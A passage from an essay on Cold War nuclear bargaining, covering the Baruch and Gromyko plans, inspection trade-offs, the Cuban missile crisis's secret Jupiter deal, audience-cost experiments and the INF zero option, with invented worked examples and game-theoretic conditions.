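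Under the Soviet plan, control would come after the ban. Papers Past's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from June 1946, describes a separate Soviet proposal for controlling peaceful uses. When the commission debated the ban in July, Gromyko maintained that each nation should punish violators within its own borders. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered by listing earlier bans that had failed, including those on poisoning wells and on certain explosive bullets, as Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* reports.

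Moscow then moved some way toward accepting inspection. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn warned in October that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system.

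This did not settle the order of the steps. On 30 December Gromyko joined the commission's debate for the first time since the 17th and objected to the American recommendations, according to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The commission adopted its report, which included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, describes it as a dead letter by early 1947.

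### What each side would have given up first

Baruch left the exact stages to a future charter, although he wanted a survey of uranium and thorium to be one of the Authority's first tasks. The order of his middle steps below is therefore a reconstruction.

| Plan | Step | The United States gives up | The Soviet Union gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch | Talks | Enough information to judge the plan | Nothing yet |
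| Baruch | Ratification | More information, and its veto on atomic punishments | Its veto on atomic punishments |
| Baruch | Survey of ores | National control of its ores | National control of its ores, and the secrecy of its mines |
| Baruch | Authority runs dangerous plants | National control of its plants | Its own route to a bomb |
| Baruch | Controls judged effective | Bomb production, all its bombs and its remaining know-how | Nothing more |
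| Gromyko | Convention takes effect | Bomb production | The right to build a bomb |
| Gromyko | Within three months | All its bombs | Nothing, since it has none |
| Gromyko | Within six months | The freedom to leave violators unpunished | The same |
| Gromyko | Later, with no date | Secrecy, to inspectors | Secrecy, to inspectors |

Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines to inspection and abandon its bomb project while the United States kept all its bombs. The Soviets would have received scientific information and help with peaceful atomic energy along the way, but the United States would not have disarmed until the last step. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its whole stock within three months in return for a signed promise that nobody could verify.

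A collapse of the bargain halfway through would also have left the two sides in different positions. The United States would still have known how to make bombs after destroying the ones it had. The Soviet Union could have expelled the surveyors, but they would already have known where its mines were.

In February 1947 Gromyko told the Security Council that the American proposals were one-sided and would put off the ban indefinitely. His speech, recorded in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), suggested narrowing the gap by signing the ban promptly while continuing to work on inspection, but Washington would still have had to disarm before it knew what the inspectors could do.

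### How much an inspector may see

Coe and Vaynman's model, which explained why the naval powers could do without inspectors, also covers weapons that outsiders cannot count. A state that lets inspectors in raises τ, the chance that a rival catches it cheating, but the inspectors may also learn where to aim bombs or which officers might join a coup.

Inspection therefore has a minimum and a maximum. The minimum is the lowest τ at which cheating does not pay. The maximum is the highest τ at which the inspecting state would rather keep the deal than use what it learns to attack or build up its own forces. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

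The maximum is the largest τ for which

1 + δW_A(τ) − k + δ[λW_B + (1 − λ)V_B] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The right side is the total value of what the two states have to divide, now and in the future. Each period's stake is worth 1, discounted by a factor δ, below 1, for each period of delay. The 1 at the start is the current period's stake, which the two states divide before either can cheat. W_A(τ) is what the inspecting state expects from attacking or racing after it has seen that much. The remaining terms give what the inspected state expects if it expels the inspectors and arms openly. It loses k, then expects W_B if it succeeds, which happens with probability λ, and V_B if it fails. If the left side is larger, no settlement can give both states enough to stay in the deal.

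The severity of the problem depends partly on what else inspectors would find at the site. They would find many more unrelated secrets at a military base in a closed society than at a civilian reactor in an open one. Anyone checking limits on AI inside a working data center would also have to consider what else inspectors would find there.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's most detailed case. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived there. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programs also guarded him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while it was encouraging plots to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, yet it kept obstructing visits to these places, and senior American officials took this as proof that it was hiding weapons.

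Inspection was technically possible in the interwar case. Allied supervisors had monitored Germany's forces after the First World War, and even the French, who were inclined to be strict, admitted that this had worked. Britain still refused inspectors on its own soil. It had promised in the Locarno Treaty to defend France against Germany, and its ministers feared that inspectors would show the French how few forces Britain had for doing so. A state may therefore worry about what inspectors will reveal to its friends as well as to its enemies.

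The superpowers made agreements where they could avoid the problem. Coe and Vaynman's appendix gives the test ban of 1963 as an example. The two sides accepted inspections for underground tests in principle but could not agree on how many, so they banned tests only in the air, in space and under water. The Soviet Union also accepted inspection in Antarctica, where it had few military secrets to protect, which suggests it did not oppose inspectors on principle.

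These cases fit the model well, but they were chosen with knowledge of how each had turned out. Iraq planned to restart its programs once sanctions ended, so fuller inspection might have prevented the 2003 war without removing the reason for the next dispute.

### Soviet objections in 1946

The model fits the Soviet position of 1946 closely. The Authority's surveyors would have mapped the Soviet Union's uranium deposits and visited its plants while the United States still had its bombs. If the United States had later decided to attack, it would have had a better list of targets.

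Direct evidence that Soviet leaders reasoned this way comes from later years. In a 1959 disarmament proposal, the Soviet Union warned that, until disarmament was complete, governments might use what inspectors learned against the security of the inspected country. A 1963 American government paper judged that the main Soviet worry about inspection was military, because access could reveal targets for a first strike. American officials had similar fears. In 1951 the CIA estimated that thorough inspection would reveal more Soviet secrets but also more American ones, and that the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" from inspections of atomic research.

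In 1946 and 1947 Gromyko spoke publicly about sovereignty, the veto and the American atomic monopoly. We can only infer that the later Soviet fears about inspectors finding targets already existed in 1946. Stalin also had a simpler reason to keep inspectors out. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash program to build a bomb, and the surveyors might have found it. Either reason could explain the Soviet refusal, so the refusal alone doesn't show which one was behind it.

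The Soviet proposals of June 1947 are consistent with both explanations. They offered an international commission whose inspectors could enter any atomic mine or plant, weigh materials and carry out special inspections if they suspected a violation. But the control agreement would accompany a ban on atomic weapons, and the Security Council would still decide on punishment, subject to the veto. A government afraid of being targeted might well open its plants only as the bombs disappeared, but one that wanted to look reasonable while it built a bomb could have made the same offer, expecting Washington to decline it.

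### Could any offer have worked?

Forty years later, in a passage quoted by the Wilson Center, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. He added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons."

That addition weakens the claim that Stalin would have built the bomb whatever Washington did. If he went ahead partly because he expected Truman to keep his bombs, an offer that cut the American stock early might have changed his calculation, but not if he wanted the bomb for its own sake. One sentence remembered decades later is too little evidence to decide between these explanations, though Stalin started the crash program ten months before Baruch spoke, which favors the second.

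Coe and Vaynman's model makes the disagreement more precise. In the model, if inspection reveals only whether a state is complying, a deal is always possible, however tempting the weapon. If the state cheats, its rival detects the cheating at once and is no worse off than without a deal. Both sides save the cost of arming as long as the deal lasts. This result assumes that a state wants weapons only for what they can win in bargaining or war. The first view of Stalin amounts to denying that assumption or saying that Washington would never have made the concessions he required.

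Others blame the offer itself. In October 1946 Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, called the Baruch Plan a device for keeping the American monopoly. A stronger charge is that Washington wrote the terms expecting Moscow to refuse them. The demand to waive the veto and the long delay before American disarmament are both consistent with that charge. But the United States had a serious reason to want a deal, because its own advisers expected the monopoly to end within a few years. It also promised to give up its bombs eventually, which would have been risky as a bluff because Stalin might have accepted.

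The American offer could have been sincere even if its terms were one-sided. The United States could tolerate a Soviet refusal, so it had little reason to offer more. To show that officials wanted a refusal, we would need records of what they planned to do if the Soviet Union accepted.

Moscow could also refuse the plan without facing a catastrophe. Baruch set no deadline and threatened no penalty for rejecting it. Stalin saw danger in accepting the plan but not in waiting, because his scientists were getting closer to a bomb, which they tested in August 1949. To win his agreement, an American offer had to be better for him than continuing without a deal.

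### What smaller steps would have changed

The two governments could have exchanged inspections of Soviet sites for limits on American bombs in stages. The United States might have stopped making bombs while surveyors visited an agreed group of Soviet mines, and then dismantled part of its stockpile as inspectors reached the processing plants. Neither side would have had to finish its part before the other began.

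An invented example shows why this might help. Arden has 30 bombs, and Brask has none but could try to build one in secret. As Arden disarms, Brask gains more from a hidden bomb. Coe and Vaynman similarly say that a limit of a hundred weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. But Brask can also tolerate more inspection as Arden disarms, because Arden has fewer bombs to aim using what the inspections reveal.

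The minimum below comes from the earlier condition, [λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k, with λ = 0.2, S = 20 and k = 2. G is Brask's gain from a secret bomb. The maximum is an assumption.

| Arden's remaining bombs | G | Minimum τ that deters cheating | Maximum τ that is safe for Brask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 90 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

If Arden insists on inspection at 0.75 before it gives up any bombs, as Baruch in effect did, Brask refuses, because inspection above 0.30 is unsafe for Brask while Arden still has all 30. If Arden destroys all 30 while inspection is still at 0.25 or lower, as under Gromyko's convention, Brask has a strong incentive to cheat. If disarmament and inspection move down the table together, each step has an inspection level that both sides can accept. Demanding everything at once, as American negotiators did of North Korea at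 Hanoi in 2019, gives up those intermediate steps.

The last step could still fail, because Arden would have its bombers and its knowledge of how to build more bombs. The safe maximum might therefore rise only to 0.70, below the 0.75 needed. The two could then stop at 15 bombs, which would fall short of abolition but leave both better off than an open race.

Smaller steps would also have let each side learn something about the other at less risk. If Stalin had refused to allow a few visits to Soviet mines in exchange for a halt in American production, Washington would have had more reason to think he wanted the bomb whatever he was offered. His refusal would not have been proof, because a state can resist inspection for other reasons, as Iraq later did when it had no weapons to hide.

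Even with smaller steps, neither side could have taken back what it had revealed, whether American bomb designs or the locations of Soviet mines. Smaller steps would not have settled the veto dispute either, though the early ones might have gone ahead without resolving it. Partial inspection would also have left time for a hidden program, so if Stalin was determined to build the bomb, he could have accepted the first steps while continuing to work on it in secret.

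To close the gap in timing, the Soviet Union proposed in January 1952 that the ban and international control take effect simultaneously, with limits on what the control body could interfere in, according to a US government chronology hosted by ICAAD, a human rights organization. By then the Soviet Union had been testing its own bombs for more than two years, and the United States no longer had a monopoly to bargain with.

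## The Cuban missile crisis: a public concession and a secret one

By 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, and each was putting nuclear missiles close to the other's territory. The United States had Jupiter missiles in Turkey under a NATO decision. In mid-October American spy planes photographed missile sites in Cuba that Soviet officials had promised never to build. Within two weeks Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed to remove the missiles. In return, President John F. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove the Jupiters. For years most people believed that the promise not to invade was his only concession.

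### A blockade before an air strike

Kennedy's advisers considered bombing the missile sites, invading Cuba and blockading it. CIA director John McCone recorded the options in a memorandum that the State Department later published. He noted that one option listed before a blockade would "in all probability" escalate into invasion and occupation, although the advisers did not all agree.

Kennedy chose the blockade and announced it on television on 22 October. He called it a quarantine because a blockade is traditionally an act of war. An air strike would have killed Soviet soldiers before Khrushchev had an offer to consider. The quarantine let Khrushchev decide what to do next, and his ships could turn back before anyone was killed.

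Many of the Soviet ships turned back. On 25 October Roger Hilsman, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, reported that apparently only tankers were still heading for Cuba. When the Americans asked the crew of one tanker, the *Bucharest*, what it was carrying, they said petroleum products, and the Americans let it through. But Hilsman's note, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States*, was titled "Soviets Continue to Seek Abandonment of Quarantine While Missiles Stay." In Schelling's terms, the quarantine could deter new deliveries but could not compel anyone to dismantle what had already arrived.

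### Two letters and one reply

On 26 October Khrushchev sent Kennedy a private letter with a vague but promising offer to remove the Soviet missiles from Cuba if the United States pledged not to invade. The next day he made a second, public offer that also required the United States to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts*, an annotated record of discussions among Kennedy's advisers, begin with the group confused about which letter to treat as the real offer.

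On 27 October, Kennedy answered Khrushchev's first offer. He agreed to pledge not to invade Cuba in exchange for the removal of the missiles, provided that the United Nations could verify the removal. He addressed Turkey only by writing that a settlement might lead to talks on "other armaments." Khrushchev could return to his own offer, but he would have to drop a public demand to do so.

Meanwhile, waiting was becoming dangerous. On the 27th a missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, killing the pilot. American ships had used depth charges against Soviet submarines. Unredacted's *Document Friday the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2010) recounts one sailor's disputed claim that his captain, in a rage, ordered the crew to arm a nuclear torpedo. Khrushchev was close to a forced catastrophic choice. If he accepted Kennedy's terms, he would retreat publicly. If he refused, he could expect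 an attack on his troops. If he waited, someone at sea or at an anti-aircraft battery might start the war without his order.

### What Robert Kennedy offered

That evening the president's brother, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone at the Justice Department. Dobrynin (1962) reported the meeting to Moscow the same day in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*. Robert Kennedy (1962) described it to the secretary of state three days later in *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin*. The two accounts differ on the points that mattered most.

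| Point | Dobrynin's cable | Robert Kennedy's memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | A reply the next day if possible, as "a request, and not an ultimatum" | A commitment by the next day, "not an ultimatum" but "a statement of fact" |
| If Moscow refuses | Bombing "in the extreme case," which would probably lead to war | The United States will remove the bases itself |
| Pledge not to invade | In exchange for halting work and disabling the missiles under international control | Also depends on Cuba ending subversion in Latin America |
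| Jupiters in Turkey | No insurmountable difficulty, but it needs four to five months and nothing public | No deal of any kind, since the matter belongs to NATO |

Robert Kennedy's account describes an ultimatum, although he did not call it one, while Dobrynin's describes a softer deadline and threat. In both accounts, the demand came with a conditional offer, so Khrushchev would get something for complying.

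Each writer had a motive to slant his account. Ambassadors like to report that they have won something, and Robert Kennedy was writing for a file that other officials might read. His memorandum originally included a sentence in which he told Dobrynin that "these matters could be resolved satisfactorily" after four or five months, but someone crossed it out by hand.

Later events support Dobrynin's account. On 29 October he brought Robert Kennedy an unsigned letter from Khrushchev about the Turkish missiles. In the Office of the Attorney General's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962), Robert Kennedy wrote that he read it twice and felt that it misdescribed their conversation. He returned it the next day. According to Dobrynin, Robert Kennedy confirmed the understanding but wanted it kept oral, and worried that such a letter might surface and damage his political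 career. The United States quietly removed the Jupiters in the spring of 1963, as Atomic Archive's *Documents of the Cuban Missile Crisis* records. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis Trading the Jupiters in Turkey*, calls the president's undertaking "a hedged promise," which fits, since nobody had signed it and the Americans could deny it.

Khrushchev accepted by radio on 28 October. Dobrynin (1962) had to explain to Robert Kennedy that he had received his instructions an hour and a half after the broadcast because of a delay at the telegraph office.

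It is less clear that the secret term persuaded Khrushchev. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, working from Soviet archives, concluded that he had already decided to retreat before he learned what Robert Kennedy had offered. If so, the Jupiter promise made the deal easier for him to accept but was not the reason he retreated. President Kennedy could not have known that when he made the offer. The records Bernstein studied do not show what the president would have done if Khrushchev had held out.

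### What each leader could show for it

Each leader needed a face-saving exit, a way to accept terms or withdraw a threat without appearing to have surrendered, and the two exits were different.

Khrushchev had said that the Soviet missiles were in Cuba to defend it, so he could publicly claim that Kennedy's pledge not to invade had achieved their purpose. Kennedy gave up little by making the pledge unless he wanted to invade. The removal of the American Jupiter missiles from Turkey was a more substantial gain for Moscow, but Khrushchev could mention it only to a small circle, so it did nothing for his reputation abroad.

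Secrecy let Kennedy give up the Jupiters without appearing to give in. American officials already considered the missiles obsolete, and Bernstein points out that Kennedy was partly responsible for installing them. Giving them up would have hurt him mainly if people saw him do it. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that announcing a unilateral withdrawal at that point would "seriously tear apart NATO." According to the National Security Archive, the White House feared that the public and the allies would see an open agreement as a concession to blackmail. The delay of four or five months also helped, because by then few people would connect the withdrawal with Cuba.

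### Castro's refusal

The agreement of 28 October did not settle how the missiles' withdrawal would be verified. Washington had asked for UN supervision and Khrushchev had accepted, but the sites were in Cuba, and Fidel Castro, who had not been part of the bargain, refused to let inspectors in. The State Department's *October 31, 1962* shows that three days after the agreement, Kennedy's advisers were still dealing with the quarantine, surveillance flights, and the talks between Castro and the UN's acting secretary-general, U Thant.

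The two governments found a way to verify the withdrawal without Castro's cooperation. Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships so that American aircraft and ships could count them. This happened to avoid the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because a photograph of a missile at sea proves that the missile has left but reveals nothing about Cuba's defenses. A second argument, over Soviet bombers in Cuba, lasted until 20 November, when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw them and Kennedy lifted the quarantine. Kennedy never turned his pledge into a formal guarantee, because the inspections it depended on had not taken place. Castro was left with an informal assurance from a country that had tried to overthrow him the year before.

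### Why a public threat is harder to withdraw

Kennedy's television address made his threat more believable because abandoning it would have hurt him politically at home. Political scientists call this harm an audience cost, an idea Fearon developed in the 1990s. A leader who retreats from a public threat may lose popularity or office, so a rival has more reason to believe a public threat than a private one. The same risk gives the leader less freedom to change course.

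A small extension of the earlier rule shows the trade-off, again with invented numbers. Arden has told Brask to remove a missile. If Brask refuses, Arden can fight at a cost K, or it can leave the missile in place, which costs L in security and a in anger at home. Arden fights when

K < L + a.

Brask does not know K and thinks any value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Let L be 40. If Arden makes its threat in private, a might be 10, and Brask sees a 50 percent chance that Arden will fight. If Arden's president makes the threat on television, a might be 40, and the chance rises to 80 percent. This chance is r in the earlier rule that Brask accepts if d + f ≤ (r − v)H. Let v be 0.1 and H be 100.

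| Arden's approach | r | d | f | d + f | (r − v)H | Brask's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private threat | 0.5 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 40 | refuses |
| Public threat | 0.8 | 35 | 40 | 75 | 70 | refuses |
| Public threat with a secret concession | 0.8 | 25 | 40 | 65 | 70 | accepts |
| Public threat with a public pledge | 0.8 | 35 | 20 | 55 | 70 | accepts |

Making the threat publicly makes it more credible, but it also makes submission more embarrassing for Brask. In this example the two effects cancel out, so Brask still refuses, and a refusal is now much more likely to end in war. A secret concession reduces d, the loss from the terms themselves, but not f, the loss of face. A public pledge reduces f, and Kennedy offered both.

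Publicity also makes it harder for the threatening side to accept only part of what it demanded. This later became a problem with public demands over Iran's uranium enrichment.

### Measuring the penalty

To test whether voters punish a president for backing down, researchers have given people a short story about a crisis and asked what they think of the president. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007), which reported the first such experiment, described a country invading its neighbor. Some Americans read that the president had said the United States would stay out. Others read that he had threatened to intervene and then did nothing. The empty threat lowered his approval by 16 percentage points, and the penalty grew when he had gone beyond verbal threats before retreating. It was clearest among politically active people, whom a president has most reason to worry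 about.

Levy, McKoy and colleagues, in *Backing Out or Backing In*, repeated the scenario in 2014 with 2,226 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They split the participants into six groups of about 370.

| What the president said | What he then did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| We will stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| We will stay out | Sent troops | 41% |
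| We will stay out | Sent troops, citing new information | 51% |
| We will send troops | Sent troops | 53% |
| We will send troops | Stayed out | 29% |
| We will send troops | Stayed out, citing new information | 65% |

The president lost 22 points by backing down from a threat, compared with never having made one (95 percent confidence interval, 16 to 30). Breaking a promise to stay out lost the president 12 points. Voters therefore seem to dislike inconsistency in either direction, though they dislike an empty threat more.

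Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that this penalty combines two objections, since some people object that the president broke his word and others that he threatened force at all. They conclude that the usual experiments may overstate how much people care about consistency. Levy's figures can be used to separate the two objections roughly. A president who threatened and then fought scored 53 percent, about the same as one who never threatened, so for the average respondent nearly all of the 22 points came from the retreat. The comparison is loose because one president went to war and the other didn't. The reactions of hawks and doves may also cancel out in the average.

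### Which excuses work

Levy's most useful result for anyone designing an offer is that 65 percent approved of a president who backed down citing new information. He said it showed that intervention was against American interests, and military experts agreed. His approval was 14 points higher than if he had never made the threat. Levendusky and Horowitz tested the same excuse in 2012. Levy and colleagues report that in that experiment 39 percent approved of a president who retreated with new information and 33 percent approved of one who never got involved, a difference that was not statistically significant. The excuse removed the approval penalty for backing down in both experiments, but it clearly raised approval only in Levy's. A follow-up by Levy's team tested the new information and the experts' agreement separately, and each reduced the penalty.

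A vaguer excuse can also reduce the penalty for retreating. *Is There a Trump Effect*, which describes an experiment run during the 2016 presidential transition, reports that Donald Trump and Barack Obama could each reduce it by calling the retreat "in America's interest." Democrats accepted this excuse from Trump despite doubting his credibility.

A leader can also do something smaller than he threatened. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Backing up, not backing down*, found that a president who followed a threat with a less hawkish policy, such as sanctions instead of an invasion, lost less support than one who did nothing. In 1962 Kennedy instead began with the smaller step, a quarantine, which kept his first public commitment well short of an air strike.

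The rival can also make retreat politically easier. *Untying Hands* (Quek 2021) showed experimentally that a country's public punishes retreat less if the other side has offered reassurance, made a counterthreat, or framed the issue in terms of shared norms. Kennedy's pledge was reassurance of this kind. A 2015 survey experiment in China by Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston, summarized by the Rising Powers Initiative, suggests caution about counterthreats. It tested five ways for a Chinese leader to justify concessions in a territorial dispute. Approval rose when the leader cited China's "peaceful identity," the harm conflict would do to its development, or UN mediation, and when the leader turned to economic sanctions. It did not rise when the leader backed down in the face of American military threats. A government that wants Beijing to compromise would therefore do better to arrange mediation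 than to threaten force.

### How much the experiments can tell

Levy's respondents answered an online survey, in no danger themselves, and did not learn how the intervention ended or how many soldiers died. A president who fought may therefore have looked much better to them than he would after a month of casualties. The sample was also young, with 86 percent under 44, compared with 44 percent of American adults. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, made a related criticism of Tomz, who had shown that leaders lose approval when they retreat but had not compared this with the approval they lose by going to war. They therefore measured approval after every outcome, including war. Kennedy's alternative to a compromise was possibly a nuclear war, which matters far more than 22 points of approval.

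Researchers also disagree about why people disapprove. Nomikos and Sambanis found in an experiment that people care more about whether the leader seems competent than about the country's reputation, and that earlier work overestimates audience costs (summarized by one of them in Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, 2019). This would explain why new information is such a good excuse, since a leader who responds to evidence looks competent.

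In 2012, Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders usually avoid threats clear enough to trap them, and that the public cares more about the policy than about a leader's consistency. A defender of the theory can reply that leaders who foresee a heavy penalty never back down, so the penalty never appears in the record. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, note that this problem has led some researchers to call audience costs "dark matter." The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test against history.

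The Cuban case gives the theory partial support. Robert Kennedy refused to put anything about Turkey on paper, which makes sense only if he expected an audience to punish the concession. But he was at least as worried about NATO governments as about voters, and he feared punishment for making a trade, whereas the theory concerns punishment for abandoning a threat. Khrushchev answered to the party leadership rather than to voters, and it removed him in 1964 with Cuba among its complaints.

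### The price of secrecy

The deal stayed secret for a long time. The ten letters the two leaders exchanged do not mention it, as Unredacted points out, and American officials kept denying it. Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, *Thirteen Days* (1969), left the deal unclear. Theodore Sorensen, the presidential adviser who edited the book, admitted in 1989 that the diaries it was based on had been more explicit and that he had changed this.

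Americans therefore spent more than two decades drawing lessons from an inaccurate account of the crisis. In that account, Kennedy stood firm and Khrushchev gave in for a pledge that required no sacrifice. An official who believed this could reasonably conclude that the way to deal with a nuclear rival is to make a public demand, move forces into place and refuse to trade. The actual settlement included a trade that Kennedy was willing to make within a day of Khrushchev's request. Leaders who take the wrong lesson may also fight to protect a reputation for firmness. Joshua Schwartz finds that reputation matters but that fighting to protect it can have unintended consequences, according to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice*.

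Secrecy has drawbacks for the parties too. Turkey had no say in a bargain about missiles on its own soil. A promise known to only a handful of people in Washington might not have survived a change of president, and Khrushchev could not have proved that it existed. His ability to embarrass Kennedy by exposing the deal gave him some protection, but exposing it would have ended the arrangement. Secrecy also suits some concessions better than others. The United States could remove 15 obsolete missiles without explaining why, but a government could hardly keep the closure of a major laboratory quiet. A public concession, such as Gorbachev's later decision to drop the link to missile defence, at least lets the other side's public see that their side received something.

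Secret concessions also distort research on how often threats work. Before 1989, someone counting successful threats from the public record would have recorded Cuba as a success achieved with a threat and a promise. The low success rates that Pauly cites for American threats come from counts of this kind. If other successes also depended on unrecorded concessions, threats without a concession work even less often than those rates suggest.

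## The zero option and the INF Treaty: a maximal demand that was accepted

Missiles in Europe again divided Washington and Moscow less than twenty years after the Jupiters left Turkey. From 1976 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile that could reach all of Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to place 572 American missiles in Western Europe, starting by the end of 1983, and in the meantime to negotiate a reduction in the Soviet ones. Diplomats called weapons of this range intermediate-range nuclear forces, or INF.

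On 18 November 1981, President Ronald Reagan proposed what became known as the zero option. *Arms Reduction and Nuclear Weapons* (Reagan, 1981) offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s and its older SS-4s and SS-5s. By his count these missiles carried 1,100 warheads, and the United States had nothing comparable in place. Moscow would have to destroy weapons it already had in exchange for the cancellation of weapons not yet deployed. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) compares this to offering "a bucket of ashes for a bucket of diamonds."

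In October 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, a sponsor of the zero option, told Reagan's advisers that the Soviets would "certainly reject" it but that the United States would look good either way, according to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*. Critics of the Baruch Plan had suspected Washington of the same tactic but had no similar record to support them. Yet Moscow accepted zero in 1987, making the offer the strongest counterexample to the view that maximal demands fail.

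### The compromise of 1982

Paul Nitze, the chief American negotiator, thought zero was a good opening position but an unlikely result. In July 1982 he went for a walk in the woods near Geneva with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, and outlined a possible deal. The Soviet Union would sharply reduce its SS-20s. The United States would deploy some cruise missiles but give up the Pershing II, a ballistic missile that would reach its targets much faster.

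Nitze had gone beyond his instructions. An official at the National Security Council warned that Nitze might have undercut the zero option by discussing anything other than zero. Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker* reports that Weinberger and his aide Richard Perle persuaded Reagan to keep the Pershing IIs. The Kremlin also rejected the deal, probably because it thought holding out could keep every American missile out of Europe. Edward Rowny, who led the parallel talks on long-range weapons, recalls in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that Moscow refused first. If so, American approval would not have saved the compromise.

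In March 1983 Reagan proposed an interim agreement that would allow both sides the same number of INF warheads worldwide, with zero still the goal. In an interview that month, preserved by the Reagan Library, he said he had promised from the start to negotiate on any legitimate proposal.

In October the Soviet Union offered to cut the SS-20s facing Western Europe from 243 to about 140, fewer than the 162 it had offered before, but only if NATO canceled its whole deployment. Washington refused, according to Time's *A Soviet Walkout*. On 22 November the West German parliament approved the Pershing IIs, and the next day the Soviet negotiators walked out. Talks did not resume until March 1985.

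### Why a long future can delay a deal

Many theorists had argued that states cooperate more readily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats would lose years of future benefits. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, agrees that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce, but points out that states must first choose among several possible agreements. If the agreement will last for decades, a state has more reason to hold out for better terms because it will benefit from them for longer.

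Fearon's model has two phases. Two states first hold out over two possible deals, each preferring a different one, until one of them concedes. They then carry out the chosen deal, and either can cheat. Let ρ be the rate at which they discount the future, so that a low ρ means the future matters a lot. A cheater gains g a year until its rival responds after a delay of Δ years, and then cooperation ends for good. Having no cooperation costs each state c a year, and z is what a state gets each year from the deal. A state will keep to the deal if

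ρΔ ≤ ln[(g + c)/(g − z)].

Lowering ρ makes this condition easier to meet. But ρ also affects the first phase. Let the whole deal be worth 1 a year, and let s be the yearly difference between a state's better and worse deals. If neither state concedes at once, the average wait for an agreement is

T = s/(ρ[1 + 2c − s]).

In the invented example below, c = 1, g = 2 and s = 1, so the state that concedes gets none of the yearly benefit. Its only gain is an end to the losses it suffers without a deal.

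| Yearly discount rate | Longest detection delay at which the deal still holds | Average wait for an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 years | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 4.1 years | 5 years |
| 5% | 8.1 years | 10 years |

Each time the discount rate halves, the deal can survive cheating that goes undetected for twice as long, but the states also take twice as long to agree on it.

Fearon's model allows for a long standoff in such cases, but also for one state conceding immediately. The model's biggest simplification is that only two deals are possible, whereas real negotiators can agree on something in between, as Nitze tried to do. Fearon argues that delay can persist even then if each side is unsure how much the other loses by waiting, because a state that loses little may hold out to prove it.

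His main arms-control cases come from the 1950s to the early 1970s, but his argument is a good fit for the INF talks up to 1985. The United States and the Soviet Union both turned down a compromise in 1982 because each hoped for something better. Soviet leaders were betting that NATO would split, since the governments due to host the missiles faced elections before the missiles arrived. In January 1984 Reagan wrote in his diary that a new offer would reward the Soviets for walking out. The two sides argued mainly about numbers, the Pershing IIs, and whether to count British and French weapons, and less about cheating.

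The model explains less about how the standoff ended. It takes each state's aims as fixed, and the Soviet Union's aims changed.

### What the wait risked

The Soviet Union had 140 SS-20s when NATO made its decision in 1979 and 360 by November 1983. The Pershing IIs then began arriving in West Germany, a short flight from Soviet targets. Soviet leaders feared these missiles could kill them before they could order a response, and Mikhail Gorbachev later called them "a gun pressed to our temple." Savranskaya and Blanton note in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that American specialists thought the missile lacked the range and accuracy for such an attack. Soviet leaders never believed them. A government that thinks it has only minutes to respond is more likely to act on a false alarm.

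The talks also collapsed at a tense time. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. In November, shortly before the walkout, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet commanders took the possibility that it was cover for a real attack.

No war followed, but that doesn't show that the delay was safe. If the standoff had added a 1 percent chance of nuclear war each year (an invented figure), the chance over six years would have been almost 6 percent. The United States got much better terms in 1987 than Nitze had discussed in 1982, but anyone who credits the hard line for those terms should also count the risk of waiting.

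### Reykjavik and the package

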